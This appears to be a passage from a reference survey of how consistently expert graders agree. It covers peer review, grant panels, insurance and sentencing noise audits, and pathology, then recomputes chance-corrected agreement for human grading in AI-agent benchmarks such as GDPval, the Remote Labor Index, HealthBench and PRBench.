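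Many of the disputed papers were borderline. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what they now thought. The chairs said the paper could have gone either way in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

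The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014. In 2021, the correlation was 0.575 before the reviewers' discussion. If each average came from three reviewers, a single reviewer's reliability was 0.29 in 2014 and 0.31 in 2021.

### Grant applications

Reviewers of grant applications, who judge research before it is done, agree about as much as reviewers of papers, or slightly less. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, analysed 2,076 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), most of them with three reviewers. Reliability was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. For 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, the corresponding figures were 0.37 and 0.64.

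Agreement was lower at four Norwegian funders. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 90,000 reviews and found single-reviewer ICCs between 0.18 and 0.29.

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) found much lower agreement in *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*. They recruited 42 scientists who had won NIH grants, divided them into four panels and gave them 25 real applications for cancer research. Before the panels met, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08.

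### Insurance, sentencing and medicine

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. They measure it with a noise audit, in which many professionals judge the same case independently. The best-known audit took place at an insurance company, and Kahneman describes it in an interview reproduced in Thingfinder's *So thats noise and you find variability* (2018). About 50 underwriters, the specialists who set premiums, read realistic cases in which a financial firm wanted insurance against fraud. The noise between any two underwriters was the difference between their premiums divided by the average of the two.

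The median difference between two underwriters' premiums was 55% of their average, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. If the two premiums averaged $10,000, for example, one might be $7,250 and the other $12,750. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, the median difference was 43%. Kahneman put the adjusters' figure at 58% in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). When the three authors asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they would expect in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%.

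Judges' sentences vary by a similar amount. *Noise*, a Next Big Idea Club summary of Sibony and Sunstein's book, cites a study of criminal sentencing in which two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years, half the average sentence of seven years.

These percentages can't be converted into an ICC without knowing how much the cases differed. If sentences for the same crime follow a bell curve, a gap of 3.5 years implies a standard deviation of about 3.1 years. One judge's reliability would be 0.50 if the average sentence varied from case to case by the same amount, and 0.80 if it varied by twice as much. The judges could therefore be more reliable than the peer reviewers, even though a defendant's sentence depends heavily on the judge.

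Pathologists agree closely on some questions and less on others. *Clinical Value of RNA Sequencing–Based Classifiers* compares three pathologists' readings of 405 breast tumours. Pairs of readings matched in 97% of cases (kappa 0.92) on whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, which show up as a stain on the slide. They matched in 75% of cases (kappa 0.58) on the tumour's grade, a summary of how abnormal the tissue looks.

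Doctors who judge long documents agree less. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, 19 trained reviewers used a manual to grade expert reports on people's capacity to work. Their agreement on the overall criterion averaged 47%, ranging from 29% to 88%, and the corresponding reliability was 0.39. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), evaluators of NeurIPS peer reviews disagreed 28% to 32% of the time, about as often as the reviewers disagreed about the papers.

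The table groups the results by measure, because figures from different measures are not comparable.

| Work judged | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Journal manuscripts (Bornmann and colleagues) | Single-grader reliability | 0.23 to 0.34 |
| Conference papers, 2014 (Cortes and Lawrence) | Single-grader reliability, converted | 0.29 |
| Conference papers, 2021 (Beygelzimer and colleagues) | Single-grader reliability, converted | 0.31 |
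| US grant applications, full range (Erosheva and colleagues) | Single-grader reliability | 0.34 and 0.37 |
| Norwegian grant applications (Hesselberg and colleagues) | Single-grader reliability | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Strong US grant applications (Pier and colleagues) | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.08 |
| Journal manuscripts | Kappa, single reviewers | 0.17 |
| Conference papers, accept or reject | Kappa, whole committees | 0.33 and 0.34 |
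| Breast tumours, grade | Kappa, single readings | 0.58 |
| Breast tumours, oestrogen receptors | Kappa, single readings | 0.92 |
| Insurance premiums | Difference between two graders | 55% |
| Insurance payouts | Difference between two graders | 43% or 58% |
| Criminal sentences | Difference between two graders | 50% |

### Severity, ranking and momentary variation

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into differences in how severe judges are, differences in how they rank cases (one may be harder on fraud and another on violence), and each judge's own inconsistency from day to day.

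Differences in severity account for little of the disagreement between peer reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence split the variance of the 2014 scores into 1.28 for a paper's quality as its reviewers jointly saw it, 0.24 for severity and 1.27 for each reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. Severity therefore makes up 16% of the error, which is the sum of the last two. The share is even smaller in Norway, where Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that removing every difference in severity would bring reviewers' scores only 1.5% closer to the average for the application. That corresponds to about 3% of the error variance (calculated for this reference). They conclude that training reviewers to be equally strict would do little by itself to reduce disagreement. But severity caused most of the error when the four physics instructors graded middling exam scripts.

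The rest of the error in peer review combines differences in how reviewers rank the work with momentary variation in their scores. The NeurIPS and Norwegian data cannot separate the two because no reviewer scored the same paper or application twice.

Medicine offers better evidence on momentary variation. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had diagnosed six months earlier. They repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of cancers still confined to the milk ducts, but for only 53% of biopsies with atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer. So for atypia, momentary variation alone is enough to keep pathologists from agreeing closely. It is less clear how much the differences in ranking would add.

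### Why some judgements are more consistent

Professions differ in many ways at once, so comparing underwriters with pathologists can't show why one group agrees more. Comparisons within a single profession allow a rough test of four explanations.

Erosheva and colleagues argue that the reviewers in Pier and colleagues' study hardly agreed because the applications were too close in quality. All 25 had eventually won funding, though nine were included in earlier versions that the NIH had turned down. In Erosheva and colleagues' own NIH data, reliability was 0.34 for the full range of applications but fell to zero when they kept only about the best two-thirds.

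That demonstration exaggerates the effect. Erosheva and colleagues chose the best applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which removes much of the spread in those scores, whatever its cause. If one panel of three had instead picked the top 18% of applications, the share that Erosheva and colleagues give for Pier's sample, and new reviewers had then scored them, a new reviewer's reliability would have fallen from 0.34 to about 0.21. This figure was calculated for this reference and assumes normally distributed scores. A follow-up analysis by Pier's group estimated a reliability of zero, with a confidence interval up to 0.14. The applications' similar quality therefore explains part of the low agreement but perhaps not all of it.

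The Norwegian data show the same effect on a larger scale. On a seven-point scale, reviewers' scores differed from an application's mean score by an average of 0.54 points at the foundation Dam and 1.00 at the Kavli Trust. Yet Dam had the lower ICC, 0.18 compared with 0.26, because its scores were bunched together. Bunching may also explain why *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement about applications for European research fellowships. That study measured agreement by how far apart the scores were, and the scores were generally high, which left little room for large differences.

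Reviewers agree more easily that work is poor than that it is good. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81% to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33% to 35% of the top ones. Part of this gap comes from where the funding cutoff was set, since two reviewers could score a weak application a whole point apart and both still reject it.

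The breast tumour study is the best test here of whether professionals agree more about checkable facts, because the same pathologists read the same tumours. They agreed most about receptors, where the evidence is a visible stain, and least about grade, which requires an overall impression. Some of the difference may be due to the scales, since receptors are either present or absent, whereas there are three grades.

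Checkable facts help graders agree only if both graders check them. At NeurIPS, some decisions split because one committee found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other missed. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 6% less disagreement among reviewers whose role required a more thorough review. But specialists in an application's subject disagreed about 15% more than panel members did. They may notice more points that are open to dispute, or funders may send them the most complex applications.

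Comparisons between academic fields don't clearly show whether reviewers agree more when they have facts to rely on. In Norway, reviewers disagreed least about mathematics and natural science and most about the humanities, as one would expect if facts help. But at the Austrian Science Fund, reliability was higher in the humanities than in the biosciences. The Austrian figures are intraclass correlations (ICCs), so they also depend on how much the applications in each field varied.

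Professionals can disagree substantially even when they have written rules. Pathologists who grade tumours by a published scheme reach a kappa of only 0.58. The reviewers of work capacity reports had a manual and training, but their reliability on individual items ranged from 0.09 to 0.89. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* found good agreement about some kinds of abnormal tissue and poor agreement about others. It recommends standardised criteria and special training, but didn't test whether they work. The evidence suggests that rules produce much more agreement when they refer to things graders can see or count than when they require interpretation.

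An underwriter who overcharges may lose the customer without learning why, and a reviewer who rejects a good paper seldom hears what became of it. This lack of feedback could plausibly explain why such professionals come to disagree with one another, but there is little evidence that it does. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a Norwegian funder where single-reviewer reliability was still only 0.29 after an attempt to raise it. They also cite a review of ten controlled trials of reviewer training that found no clearly effective method. A study of European applications did find that reviewers with experience of a particular funding scheme disagreed less, but they may differ from newcomers in other ways.

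### What discussion does

Many professions deal with disagreement by having people talk it over. Pier and colleagues filmed their four panels doing so under the NIH's procedures. In each panel, three reviewers scored each application in advance, from 1 for the best to 9 for the worst. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications for about 15 minutes each, and every member gave each of those applications a final score.

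Agreement within the panels clearly increased. Average alpha for the assigned reviewers rose from 0.09 to 0.55, and it reached 0.67 when the other members' scores were included. In every panel, the gap between the three reviewers' highest and lowest scores shrank by about half or more.

Agreement between panels, however, fell after discussion, from an alpha of 0.23 for the panels' average scores to −0.05. For example, the advance scores for an application that Pier and colleagues call "Molloy" averaged 3.0 in each of two panels. In the first panel, all three reviewers announced a final score of 4, and the chair remarked that this was very good for an application with such serious problems. One reviewer then changed to 5, and the other two immediately followed. In the second panel, the reviewers' average stayed at 3.0.

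The evidence that discussion drove the panels apart in general is weaker, and only suggestive. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between panels grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points (p = 0.051). But a panel discussed an application only if its own reviewers had scored it well, so the advance scores in this comparison were bound to be similar. Four panels gave another application, "Stavros", advance scores of 4.7, 4.0, 3.3 and 2.0. The two panels with the worst scores, 4.7 and 4.0, never discussed it, so its initial gap counts as 1.3 points instead of 2.7. The change in alpha has a similar problem, because only the discussed applications have final scores. Still, nothing in the study indicates that discussion brought the panels closer together.

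Larger experiments suggest that discussion has little or no effect on the reliability of scores. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. Pier and colleagues also describe a Finnish experiment in which 30 reviewers, randomly divided into two panels, judged the same 65 applications, and discussion did not make their scores more reliable. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites studies in which discussion moved only an estimated 10% to 13% of applications across the funding line.

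Conferring may also have inflated the reliability of the 2014 NeurIPS scores. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that half of the variance in reviewers' scores, after correction for severity, reflects quality that other reviewers also see. If so, the average scores of two committees of three should correlate at about 0.75 (calculated for this reference), but the actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence call the two results consistent, but they compare the 0.55 with 0.50, the correlation expected between two single reviewers. One possible reason for the shortfall is that reviewers on the same committee influenced one another, so the estimate counts some agreement specific to that committee as quality.

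Discussion can still be useful, for instance when only one grader has noticed that a proof is faulty. But agreement measured after discussion shows how well the panel settled its differences, and a second panel might settle them differently. Measuring how consistent the graders are requires recording their grades before they confer.

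## How consistent are expert grades of AI agents' work?

Graders for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index work separately, so discussion cannot inflate their agreement. The published agreement rate is 70.8% for GDPval and 94.4% for the Remote Labor Index, but after a correction for chance, the Index's graders look no more consistent than GDPval's. Nearly every deliverable in the Index failed, and two graders who fail almost everything will agree most of the time even if they pass different deliverables.

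### GDPval

OpenAI built the *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) from the work of 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs and supplied a reference deliverable for each. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. The human grading covers the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, five from each occupation.

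A grader from the same occupation receives the request, any attached files, and two or more unlabelled deliverables. The grader ranks the deliverables and explains the ranking in writing. Besides correctness, graders often consider structure, style and appearance. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the file names but did not change the content, so graders could sometimes guess the source of a deliverable. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

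Each of seven models produced three deliverables per task, and three graders compared each deliverable with the professional's, so each model had nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total. A comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the expert was grading a task for the first time.

In each comparison, the model wins, ties or loses. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard gives both the share of wins and the share of wins plus ties, so a quoted "win rate" may or may not include ties. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

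To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues code a loss as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1. For two graders' verdicts H1 and H2 on the same deliverable,

agreement = 1 − |H1 − H2|

Identical verdicts therefore score 1, a win against a loss scores 0, and a tie against either scores 0.5. The average over all pairs of graders was 70.8%. (This leaves out 12 tasks that the project's experimental AI grader could not handle.)

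The 70.8% figure includes half credit for ties, so it is not the share of identical verdicts. If a tenth of all verdicts were ties, two experts in the same occupation gave the same verdict in 61% to 71% of comparisons and preferred opposite deliverables in 19% to 29%, or at least once in every five or six (calculated for this reference).

Weighted kappa and the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha can both measure agreement on ordinal grades, which are ordered steps. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and alpha "less directly applicable here" because the grades are ordinal, which is a fair objection to plain kappa. GDPval's formula is the same as the observed-agreement part of a weighted kappa with linear weights, which are standard. Both give 0.5 of full credit when one grade is a tie and the other a win, while the quadratic weights described earlier would give 0.75. Unlike weighted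 kappa, GDPval's formula doesn't account for the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose that 60% of verdicts were losses, 10% ties and 30% wins. Two graders with these habits whose verdicts were unrelated would give opposite verdicts in 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 36% of cases, and exactly one of them would call a tie in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Chance agreement is then 1 − 0.36 − 0.18/2 = 0.55, and

weighted kappa = (0.708 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.35

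The result depends on the assumed split, as these calculations for this reference show:

| Losses | Ties | Wins | Chance agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 20% | 63% | 0.21 |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 55% | 0.35 |
| 55% | 20% | 25% | 57% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 51% | 0.40 |

Win rates for five of the seven models average 33%, ranging from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Assuming a tenth of verdicts were ties, that average implies a weighted kappa of 0.27 if all the rates count ties and 0.37 if none do. GDPval's graders were more consistent than journal reviewers, whose kappa averaged 0.17, and less consistent than pathologists grading breast tumours, who reached 0.58. The comparison is rough because the scales and weights differ.

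A second result from the same study supports this estimate. Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's and asked other experts how bad they were. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. If 60% of verdicts are losses, the range of opposite verdicts above implies a figure between 16% and 24%. The new experts may have been reluctant to choose this option, because it was worded as a disagreement with the first grader. Their most common rating was that GPT-5's work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's, so many of the losses were probably close.

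Graders agreed more about weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to weaker models' work being easier to tell apart from a professional's, but chance also explains part of it. If GPT-4o wins 12.5% of comparisons and we ignore ties, two graders with unrelated verdicts would still agree 78% of the time. They would agree only 50% of the time about a model that wins half its comparisons. Raw agreement should therefore fall as models approach the professionals' level, even if graders are just as careful.

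### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 completed freelance projects, most of them from people who work through the platform Upwork. The projects include animation, architecture, product design, game development and audio production. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours.

The grader reads the client's brief, studies the freelancer's deliverable and compares the agent's with it. A grade of 1 means the agent's work is clearly worse and a reasonable client would not accept it. A grade of 2 means it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's does and a client would accept it, and a 3 means it is also better overall. Grades of 2 and 3 count as passes, and a majority of three graders decides whether the agent passes a project. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects it passes.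 Mazeika and colleagues chose this overall verdict after finding that detailed rubrics often failed to capture whether a project was really complete.

The "reasonable client" standard is meant to keep graders' personal taste out of the verdict. In the training materials, graders were instructed to allow the agent any minor flaw that the freelancer's work also had, and to stop and fail a project as soon as they found a critical flaw. The materials also listed common faults of AI work, such as unreadable text in images. Unlike GDPval's graders, they knew which deliverable was the human's.

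Graders had up to 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 minutes on average, about a tenth of the time a GDPval expert needed for a new task. They could work quickly because so many deliverables were obviously inadequate. Nearly 18% had technical faults such as corrupted or empty files, and 36% were incomplete, such as a video that ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240, and the six agents averaged 1.75%.

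The share of the 94.4% agreement that is due to chance depends on how often individual graders passed a deliverable. If they passed 3% of deliverables, chance agreement is 0.03² + 0.97² = 0.942, and kappa is about 0.04. If they passed 5%, chance agreement is 0.905, and kappa is 0.41. The 94.4% could therefore have come from graders who barely agreed beyond chance on which work was acceptable, or from graders about as consistent as GDPval's.

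The automation rates narrow this range. The calculations here, made for this reference, assume that 94.4% is the agreement between pairs of individual graders and that 1.75% of deliverables passed by majority vote. Kappa is then 0.14 if all of those passes were 2–1 votes and 0.36 if all were unanimous. Individual graders would have passed about 3.4% of deliverables in the first case and 4.5% in the second. Between 8% and 10% of deliverables would have received a pass from at least one of their three graders, around five times as many as passed by majority vote. An agent's score therefore depends heavily on the rule for combining votes.

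To catch wrong verdicts, Mazeika and colleagues checked every pass themselves, which was feasible because there were few. Two of them also regraded one randomly chosen deliverable from each of 50 projects and found none that graders had wrongly failed. They conclude with 95% confidence that graders wrongly failed at most 5.8% of deliverables. This rules out large errors, but the limit is more than twice the best agent's score, so an agent's true automation rate could still be two or three times the reported one.

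The 94.4% also comes from graders whom Mazeika and colleagues had trained to agree. The researchers revised the instructions and checked graders' work until agreement on a sample of projects reached at least 85%, and agreement under the final instructions was 94.4%. Amabile's technique doesn't allow such training, which may also have made the graders stricter. If two graders disagree on 15% of deliverables, they must pass at least 7.5% on average, because one of them passes each disputed deliverable. That is well above the 3.4% to 4.5% estimated for the final round.

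#### Comparing two agents

Since nearly every agent failed nearly every project, the automation rate barely distinguishes the agents. Graders therefore also compared two agents' deliverables for the same project, with the freelancer's work alongside. They decided which deliverable was closer to something a client would accept and which was higher quality, and they could declare a draw on either question. Each comparison took 17.4 minutes on average.

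Two graders gave the same verdict (a preference for one agent, a preference for the other, or a draw) in 56.9% of cases and preferred opposite agents in 5.9%. In the remaining 37.2%, only one grader saw a difference. Mazeika and colleagues compare the 56.9% with 33% for random verdicts, which assumes that all three verdicts were equally common. They also conclude that graders nearly always agreed on which agent was better, but this counts the 37.2% as no disagreement. When both graders had a preference, they chose the same agent 88% of the time if a third of all verdicts were draws, and 81% if half were (calculated for this reference).

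GDPval's formula gives half credit when one grader calls a draw and the other states a preference. By that formula, the Index's graders agreed 75.5% of the time, compared with 70.8% for GDPval's. The Index's graders may therefore have been slightly more consistent, although comparisons are also easier when one agent delivers a corrupted file. The Index's weighted kappa is 0.45 if a third of verdicts were draws and 0.35 if half were.

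#### After the scores rose

Mazeika and colleagues predicted that agreement on the automation rate would fall as agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time. The work has since improved. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives automation rates of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable 5's rate was the highest by July 2026, more than six times the original best. Part of the rise comes from a better set-up, in which agents had up to 24 hours per project and a second AI criticised their drafts.

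These scores came without a new agreement figure, and Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still quoted 94.4% beside the July results. That figure almost certainly no longer holds. If graders now pass about 15.8% of an agent's deliverables and are as consistent as before, with a kappa between 0.14 and 0.36, their raw agreement on that agent would be between 77% and 83%. Agreement of 94.4% would require a kappa of 0.79 (calculated for this reference). So the prediction would probably come true even if the new deliverables were no harder to grade.

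Newer agents' work is probably harder to grade. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture of a renovated bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was meant to show was untextured and malformed. A grader who looked only at the picture might pass the work, but would not after opening the model. Such cases create disagreement between careful and hurried graders, which the corrupted files that agents submitted in 2025 did not.

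### Health

In many other benchmarks, experts mark whether a deliverable meets each item on a list, which should leave them less room to disagree than an overall verdict would. HealthBench, a benchmark of chatbots' answers to health questions, offers the largest test. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 marks by 186 physicians. Each mark records whether an answer met one of 34 criteria on matters such as referring emergencies and asking for missing information.

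Exactly two physicians graded almost every combination of answer and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two who each did so at that rate, but independently, would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35%. This gives a kappa of about 0.37 (calculated for this reference), close to the estimate for GDPval. However, the physicians were judging single points in short answers rather than a whole day's work.

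Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in the marks to physicians' severity, 15.8% to differences between criteria, and the remaining 81.8% to disagreement and inconsistency. The last figure overstates the disagreement because their statistical model has no term for the individual answer, so it also includes real differences between answers that both physicians noticed. A kappa of 0.37 means that two physicians' marks share about 37% of their variance, which leaves roughly 60% for disagreement other than severity. Severity then accounts for about 4% of the error, nearly as small a share as among Norwegian grant reviewers.

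The same confusion affects Borgohain and Mariathas's comparison with another study of medical AI, in which clinicians had an ICC of 0.43. They call this substantially higher than their own 2.4%, but the 2.4% measures how much physicians differ in severity, so a low value is good. The 0.43 should be compared with their 0.37, and on that comparison the two studies agree fairly well.

Graders seem to disagree more when a question lacks information than when medical knowledge is unsettled. Other physicians had tagged some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Graders split on 28.0% of marks when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, on 13.4% when medical knowledge was unsettled, and on 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. This suggests that benchmark designers could reduce disagreement by writing more complete tasks. But the effect is modest, since the tags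 explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Part of it may also be due to chance, because graders split more often when the pass rate is closer to half.

Borgohain and Mariathas also find that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagree on those in between. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers measure an answer's quality by the same physicians' marks, so an answer on which two physicians split counts as middling. When the researchers left each grader's own mark out of the measure, the pattern remained but explained only 3% of the variation.

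### Law and finance

In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) found higher agreement in law and finance. They recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks, each with 10 to 30 weighted criteria. For 101 of the tasks, two experts marked which criteria the answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met. The experts' kappa was 0.589.

One likely reason is that PRBench's criteria are easier to check. Each had to be limited to one point, include everything a grader needs to judge it, and be worded so that most readers would agree on the verdict. An example is whether an answer discusses a particular section of the US tax code. In HealthBench, by contrast, AI classifiers labelled about 70% of the criteria as calling for a value judgement. But within HealthBench, the wording of a criterion explains only about 1% of the disagreement, so the difference between the two benchmarks probably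 has other causes too.

The true kappa in PRBench may be slightly higher. Akyürek and colleagues also give a macro F1 of 0.813 for the two experts. F1 for met criteria is twice the number that both experts marked as met, divided by the total number of "met" marks that the two gave. Macro F1 is the average of this figure and the same figure for unmet criteria. A little algebra shows that

macro F1 = (1 + Scott's pi) / 2

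Scott's pi, the similar measure mentioned earlier, is never higher than kappa. A macro F1 of 0.813 therefore requires a kappa of at least 0.63, and with a kappa of 0.589, macro F1 can be at most 0.79. Unless the two figures come from different sets of grades, at least one of them is wrong.

The formula is also useful for other benchmarks, because many publish only macro F1. Borgohain and Mariathas quote macro F1 values of 0.57 to 0.73 for agreement between HealthBench's physicians, depending on the theme. These correspond to chance-corrected agreement of 0.14 to 0.46, so physicians agreed very little on some themes, although the overall figure is 0.37.

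The formula works only if it compares individual graders. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians independently judged an AI's answers to 159 clinical questions. The study then compares each physician's verdict with the one the other two shared, or with a fourth physician's decision where those two disagreed. A physician will usually match such a combined verdict more often than a single colleague's, so the results will look better than a kappa between two people even if the physicians are no more consistent.

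### Benchmarks with AI graders

In most of the recent benchmarks of professional work, experts write the criteria and an AI applies them. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) compares seven benchmarks similar to its own, and GDPval is the only one that people grade. The others include ProfBench, which has 80 tasks and 2,448 criteria from fields such as finance and consulting, and two benchmarks from the APEX family by Mercor, a recruitment company.

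*The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes APEX, a benchmark for single answers. It has 400 tasks for investment bankers, consultants, lawyers and primary care doctors, with about 15 criteria per task. In one published example, the agent has to calculate investors' annual return from the sale of a heating supplies distributor. The answer passes if it lies between 29.49% and 30.09%, a criterion that competent graders could hardly disagree about.

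*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that work with files, email and spreadsheets. Its AI grader matched experts' marks on 98.5% of 747 criteria. About 28% of the criteria were met, so the high agreement is not just a result of nearly every criterion failing. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.96 (calculated for this reference). This does not measure how often two experts would agree, but the AI could hardly have matched the experts' marks so closely if those marks were erratic.

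These criteria leave graders little room to disagree because someone has already decided what a good answer must contain, but experts can disagree about that decision too. Vidgen and colleagues had other professionals complete 96 of the tasks from scratch, and found that about one in ten had a minor fault in its instructions, criteria or background data. In PRBench, a separate expert reviewed the finished criteria and endorsed 93.9% of them, although approving a colleague's criterion is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

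*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Human graders worked on business cases and wrote their own rubrics before scoring the answers. Their rubrics varied in length even though all the graders had the same case and model solution. An AI grader with its own rubric gave scores that had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the human scores, which the study describes as close to the agreement among the human graders. A correlation near 0.54 is well below the APEX figure, as expected when graders choose the criteria as well as apply them.

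Scores on these benchmarks have also risen quickly. The best agent on APEX-Agents passed 24.0% of tasks in the original study, and by September 2026 Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed a top score of 75.5% on a revised version of the benchmark. The 98.5% figure was measured on the work of much weaker agents, so it needs to be checked again for the same reason as the Remote Labor Index's 94.4%.

### Consulting

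Asthana and colleagues' own benchmark uses human experts as graders but does not report how much they agree. It contains 70 management consulting tasks with deliberate traps, such as a footnote that contradicts the main text. Three AI research agents each attempted every task, producing 210 responses. A former consultant from a leading firm graded each response from 0 to 3 on five criteria: data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, precision and format. Each response was also scored on about 15 yes/no checks specific to its task.

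A second consultant then reviewed the grades and could confirm them, change them with a written reason, or send them back. This catches mistakes the first grader overlooked, such as an invented citation. But the reviewer sees the first consultant's grades and may confirm a 2 that they probably wouldn't have given independently. Asthana and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate a kappa from such a review, and they plan to have two experts grade some responses independently in the next version.

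The scoring rules make the missing figure more important. Half of a response's score, out of 100, comes from the checks and half from the average grade, but a 0 on any criterion makes the whole score 0. For example, a response that passes 80% of the checks and receives grades of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 would score 77. If another consultant gave a 0 instead of the 1, the response would score 0.

In the paper's tables, this rule lowers Claude Opus 4.6's average from 50 to 39 but leaves that of OpenAI's o3-deep-research at 61. Claude received at least one 0 on 29 of its 70 responses, while o3-deep-research received one on only seven. (Parts of the paper's text list the agents in the opposite order from its tables.) Claude may well have made more serious errors, since 22 of its zeros were for data integrity, where graders can check a figure against its source. But it isn't known how many of the zeros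 a second grader would also have given.

Grades on the five criteria were also correlated with each other, at 0.60 on average. Asthana and colleagues infer that the rubric measures two or three underlying qualities rather than five. Alternatively, consultants who liked a response overall may have given it higher grades on every criterion. Independent grades from a second consultant would help distinguish between the two explanations.

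### Agreement across the benchmarks

In the table, "est." marks values calculated for this reference under the assumptions above. The pass/fail decisions in the Remote Labor Index have the highest raw agreement between human graders, but probably the lowest agreement after correction for chance.

| Benchmark and field | Graders per item | Scale | Raw agreement | Corrected agreement | What the figures leave out |
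|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, 44 occupations (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 3 | Win, tie or loss against a professional | 70.8%, with half credit for ties | About 0.35 (est.) | Allowance for chance |
| Remote Labor Index, freelance projects (Mazeika and colleagues) | 3, majority decides | 1 to 3, where 2 or 3 passes | 94.4% | 0.14 to 0.36 (est.) | How many deliverables individual graders passed; the stronger agents of 2026 |
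| Remote Labor Index, agent against agent | 2 or 3 | Either agent, or a draw | 56.9% | 0.35 to 0.45 (est.) | The share of draws |
| HealthBench, health (Borgohain and Mariathas) | Usually 2 | Criterion met or not | 77.5% | 0.37 (est.) | Whether physicians would repeat their own marks |
| PRBench, law and finance (Akyürek and colleagues) | 2, on 101 tasks | Criterion met or not | – | 0.59, or at least 0.63 (est.) | Whether experts would choose the same criteria |
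| APEX-Agents, banking, consulting and law (Vidgen and colleagues) | 1 AI, checked against experts | Criterion met or not | 98.5%, AI with experts | 0.96, AI with experts (est.) | Agreement between experts |
| Consulting research (Asthana and colleagues) | 1, reviewed by a second | 0 to 3 on five criteria | None | None | Any independent second grade |

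## Who is qualified to grade, and what distorts their grades?

Experienced professionals are expensive, so anyone who needs agents' work graded may want cheaper graders. Creativity researchers have the same problem when they use poets and artists as judges, and several have tested whether less qualified people give the same grades. Novices mostly don't, but people with some training in the field often give similar grades.

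### Experts, novices and people in between

*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) compared creativity grades from ten published poets, the panel mentioned earlier, with grades from 106 students. Both groups graded very short science-fiction poems that 205 other college students had each spent ten minutes writing. The two groups' average grades correlated at only 0.22.

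The students' average grades had a panel reliability of 0.94, so another hundred students would have put the poems in nearly the same order. The students shared a taste, but it differed from the poets'. They also gave higher grades, with an average of 4.47 compared with the poets' 3.09. This gap is hard to interpret because the highest average grade listed for a poem from the students is 6.88, on a scale that ran from 1 to 6.

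*Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009) made the same comparison for 203 short stories, with ten published writers as the experts. The correlation was 0.71.

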